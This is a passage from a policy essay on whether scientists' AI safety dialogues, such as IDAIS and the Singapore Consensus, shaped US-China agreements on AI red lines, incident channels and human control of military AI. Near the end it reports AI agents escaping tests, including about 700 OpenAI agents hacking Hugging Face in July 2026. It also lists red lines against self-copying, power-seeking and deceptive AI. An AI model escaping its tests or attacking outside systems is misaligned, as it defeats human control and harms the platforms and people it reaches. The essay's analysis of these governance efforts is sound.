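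| Beijing, March 2024 | Ban AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers or helps with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks | Company safety commitments at Seoul, May 2024 |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, proof of safety before deployment, money for verification | US-China channel for AI incidents, September 2026 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety tests, global red lines with an international body to check them, AI that is safe by design | China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 |

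The first request, from CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, was unusually exact in asking governments to fund outside safety research in at least the same proportion as companies. No government is known to have adopted that target. The institutes were set up afterwards, but Britain had announced its own five days before the scientists met. In Shanghai, the scientists signed their statement on the sidelines of the conference that issued China's action plan, according to aisafetychina's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI. Officials must have drafted most of the plan before then.

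There is better evidence that the Beijing statement influenced a later agreement. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* quotes its demand that no system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the statement, and two months later Zhipu joined the company safety commitments at Seoul, which also dealt with intolerable risks. But the scientists wanted the same red lines for everyone, while the Seoul text let each firm set its own. Zhang may also have signed both texts because Zhipu wanted a good reputation abroad.

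For the Venice meeting, the IDAIS scientists chose a phrase that diplomats could easily repeat, and used it in the title of their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). In 2025 President Xi said that AI should be a public good for the international community, but he was arguing for wider access to AI, whereas the scientists wanted states to share the work of making it safe. Chinese leaders had also called other things public goods before, so Xi may not have taken the phrase from the statement. According to the extract in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the statement also asked developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the red lines the scientists had set out earlier in Beijing. The scientists were building on their earlier text, even if governments were not.

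Officials heard the proposals. IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own history, describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and reports that the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. It doesn't mention any government adopting a statement. Some of the Chinese signatories had long been close to policymaking, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Xue Lan, who has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. Such people can reach officials without publishing anything, which would help them influence policy but make that influence hard to document.

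The dialogues have broadened the conversation mainly by bringing in China. No signatory on the organisers' list works at an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed about human control

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI directly since 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed in Peru on human control of nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks had dealt with related questions for years before that agreement. In 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and national security, led by John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying. Its subjects included human control of weapons that use AI.

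This case meets the tests of people and timing, but the wording has another possible source. The United States, Britain and France had already committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials could have taken the sentence from their own policy and pressed China to accept it. The dialogue may have made it easier for China to agree, but historians would need Chinese testimony or documents to show that, and neither is public.

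#### The talks of 2026

Official US-China talks on AI resumed under President Trump, though reporters disagree about when. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the two countries agreed to a new round at the Beijing summit in May. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the leaders discussed the idea there but didn't formalise it. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi's state visit followed that week, and the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November.

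| Meeting | China's version | American version |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "AI Dialogue", next meeting in November, and a channel for AI incidents | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Coordinate, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control" | Trump: some "joint guardrails". Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

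Both governments have put the September agreement in writing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel seventh of eight. The channel scores two out of five as a practical agreement. The text names both governments and a specific act, but it gives no deadline or means of checking, and there is no sign yet that the channel is working. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes it as one of several modest steps at a summit without major breakthroughs.

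The United States and China didn't settle on a name for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". China's text uses "AI" throughout. The difference may be only branding, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for all AI. But researchers use the term for systems far more capable than people, so an official could reasonably be unsure whether a "super intelligence incident" includes a hacked chatbot.

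In November the accounts differed in substance. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. China's official account of the AI talks, as quoted by Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was a single line that doesn't mention military decisions, so it doesn't show which rule the leaders meant or whether Xi would describe it in the same way. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the rule would work.

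China's phrase about human control appeared in ethical norms for AI that the Chinese government's expert committee published in September 2021, when Xue Lan chaired it. That was two years before the first IDAIS meeting, so the scientists' dialogues can't have been its source. If experts did put the phrase into Chinese diplomacy, they probably did so at home, through an official committee. Chinese leaders have since repeated the idea often. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, includes a promise that people will be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

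Repeating the phrase did not bring the US and Chinese governments much closer. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi asked for safeguards in Washington while Trump resisted curbs. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes them taking much the same positions in Shenzhen.

### Whether the experts made a difference

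Sceptics doubt that these meetings change minds, because the people who come already agree. Of the 20 people IDAIS lists as signing its first statement, 11 also signed the next two. Six of the eight members of Singapore's first committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement. A statement from such a group may show only what its members already thought. By contrast, historians can point to Soviet scientists who arrived at Pugwash opposed to limits on missile defence and later supported them. IDAIS publishes signatures but not disagreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone changed their mind there.

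The incident channel fits well with the view that leaders act when their interests change. The scientists in Venice had asked for emergency agreements in September 2024, but Washington and Beijing set up none for almost two years. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists further escapes that summer by models from Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot. Both governments now had a domestic reason to want a warning from the other, and they agreed on the channel within about ten weeks.

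Companies may also be following their own interests. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to September 2026, which found that only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. Since then, Tencent has published outside tests of severe risks in its newest model, and DeepSeek has commissioned a test of whether one of its models could escape human control. The scientists had asked for independent testing. But neither company is listed as a contributor to either edition of the Singapore Consensus, and Thorbecke attributes the change mainly to pressure at home and the debate abroad.

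Defenders of the dialogues can accept most of this. They can argue that somebody has to have an agreement ready when leaders suddenly want one, without claiming that experts create the will to agree. The political scientist John Kingdon described American policymaking similarly in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), saying that proposals go unadopted for years until a crisis or an election creates an opportunity.

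A text prepared in advance is more useful when it would be hard for officials to write themselves. They didn't need scientists to think of a hotline, since Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963. Proving that a rival hasn't secretly trained a dangerous model is much harder, and diplomats could not invent a method in the week before a summit. The nearest equivalents to the sealed earthquake detectors of 1962 are the Venice statement's request for verification research and the Singapore Consensus's discussion of hardware that can prove compliance. These are therefore probably the most useful things the talks have produced, even though no government has adopted either.

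Experts also disagree about whether trust has to come first. George Chen of the Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the US-China talks would become substantive only after the two sides had built mutual trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University replied, in effect, that an alert system needs only shared vulnerabilities, named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. Sun is probably right about what it takes to set one up, but getting both sides to use it may take more. In 1999, after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts, even though the two governments had ways to call each other.

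In the same article, Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies raised a further difficulty with an alert system for AI, which is that the private sector isn't part of it. If an AI system escapes from a company's test, the company's engineers will probably notice before any government does. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance, so for now the unofficial talks, unlike the official channel, connect some of the firms that would need to raise the alarm.
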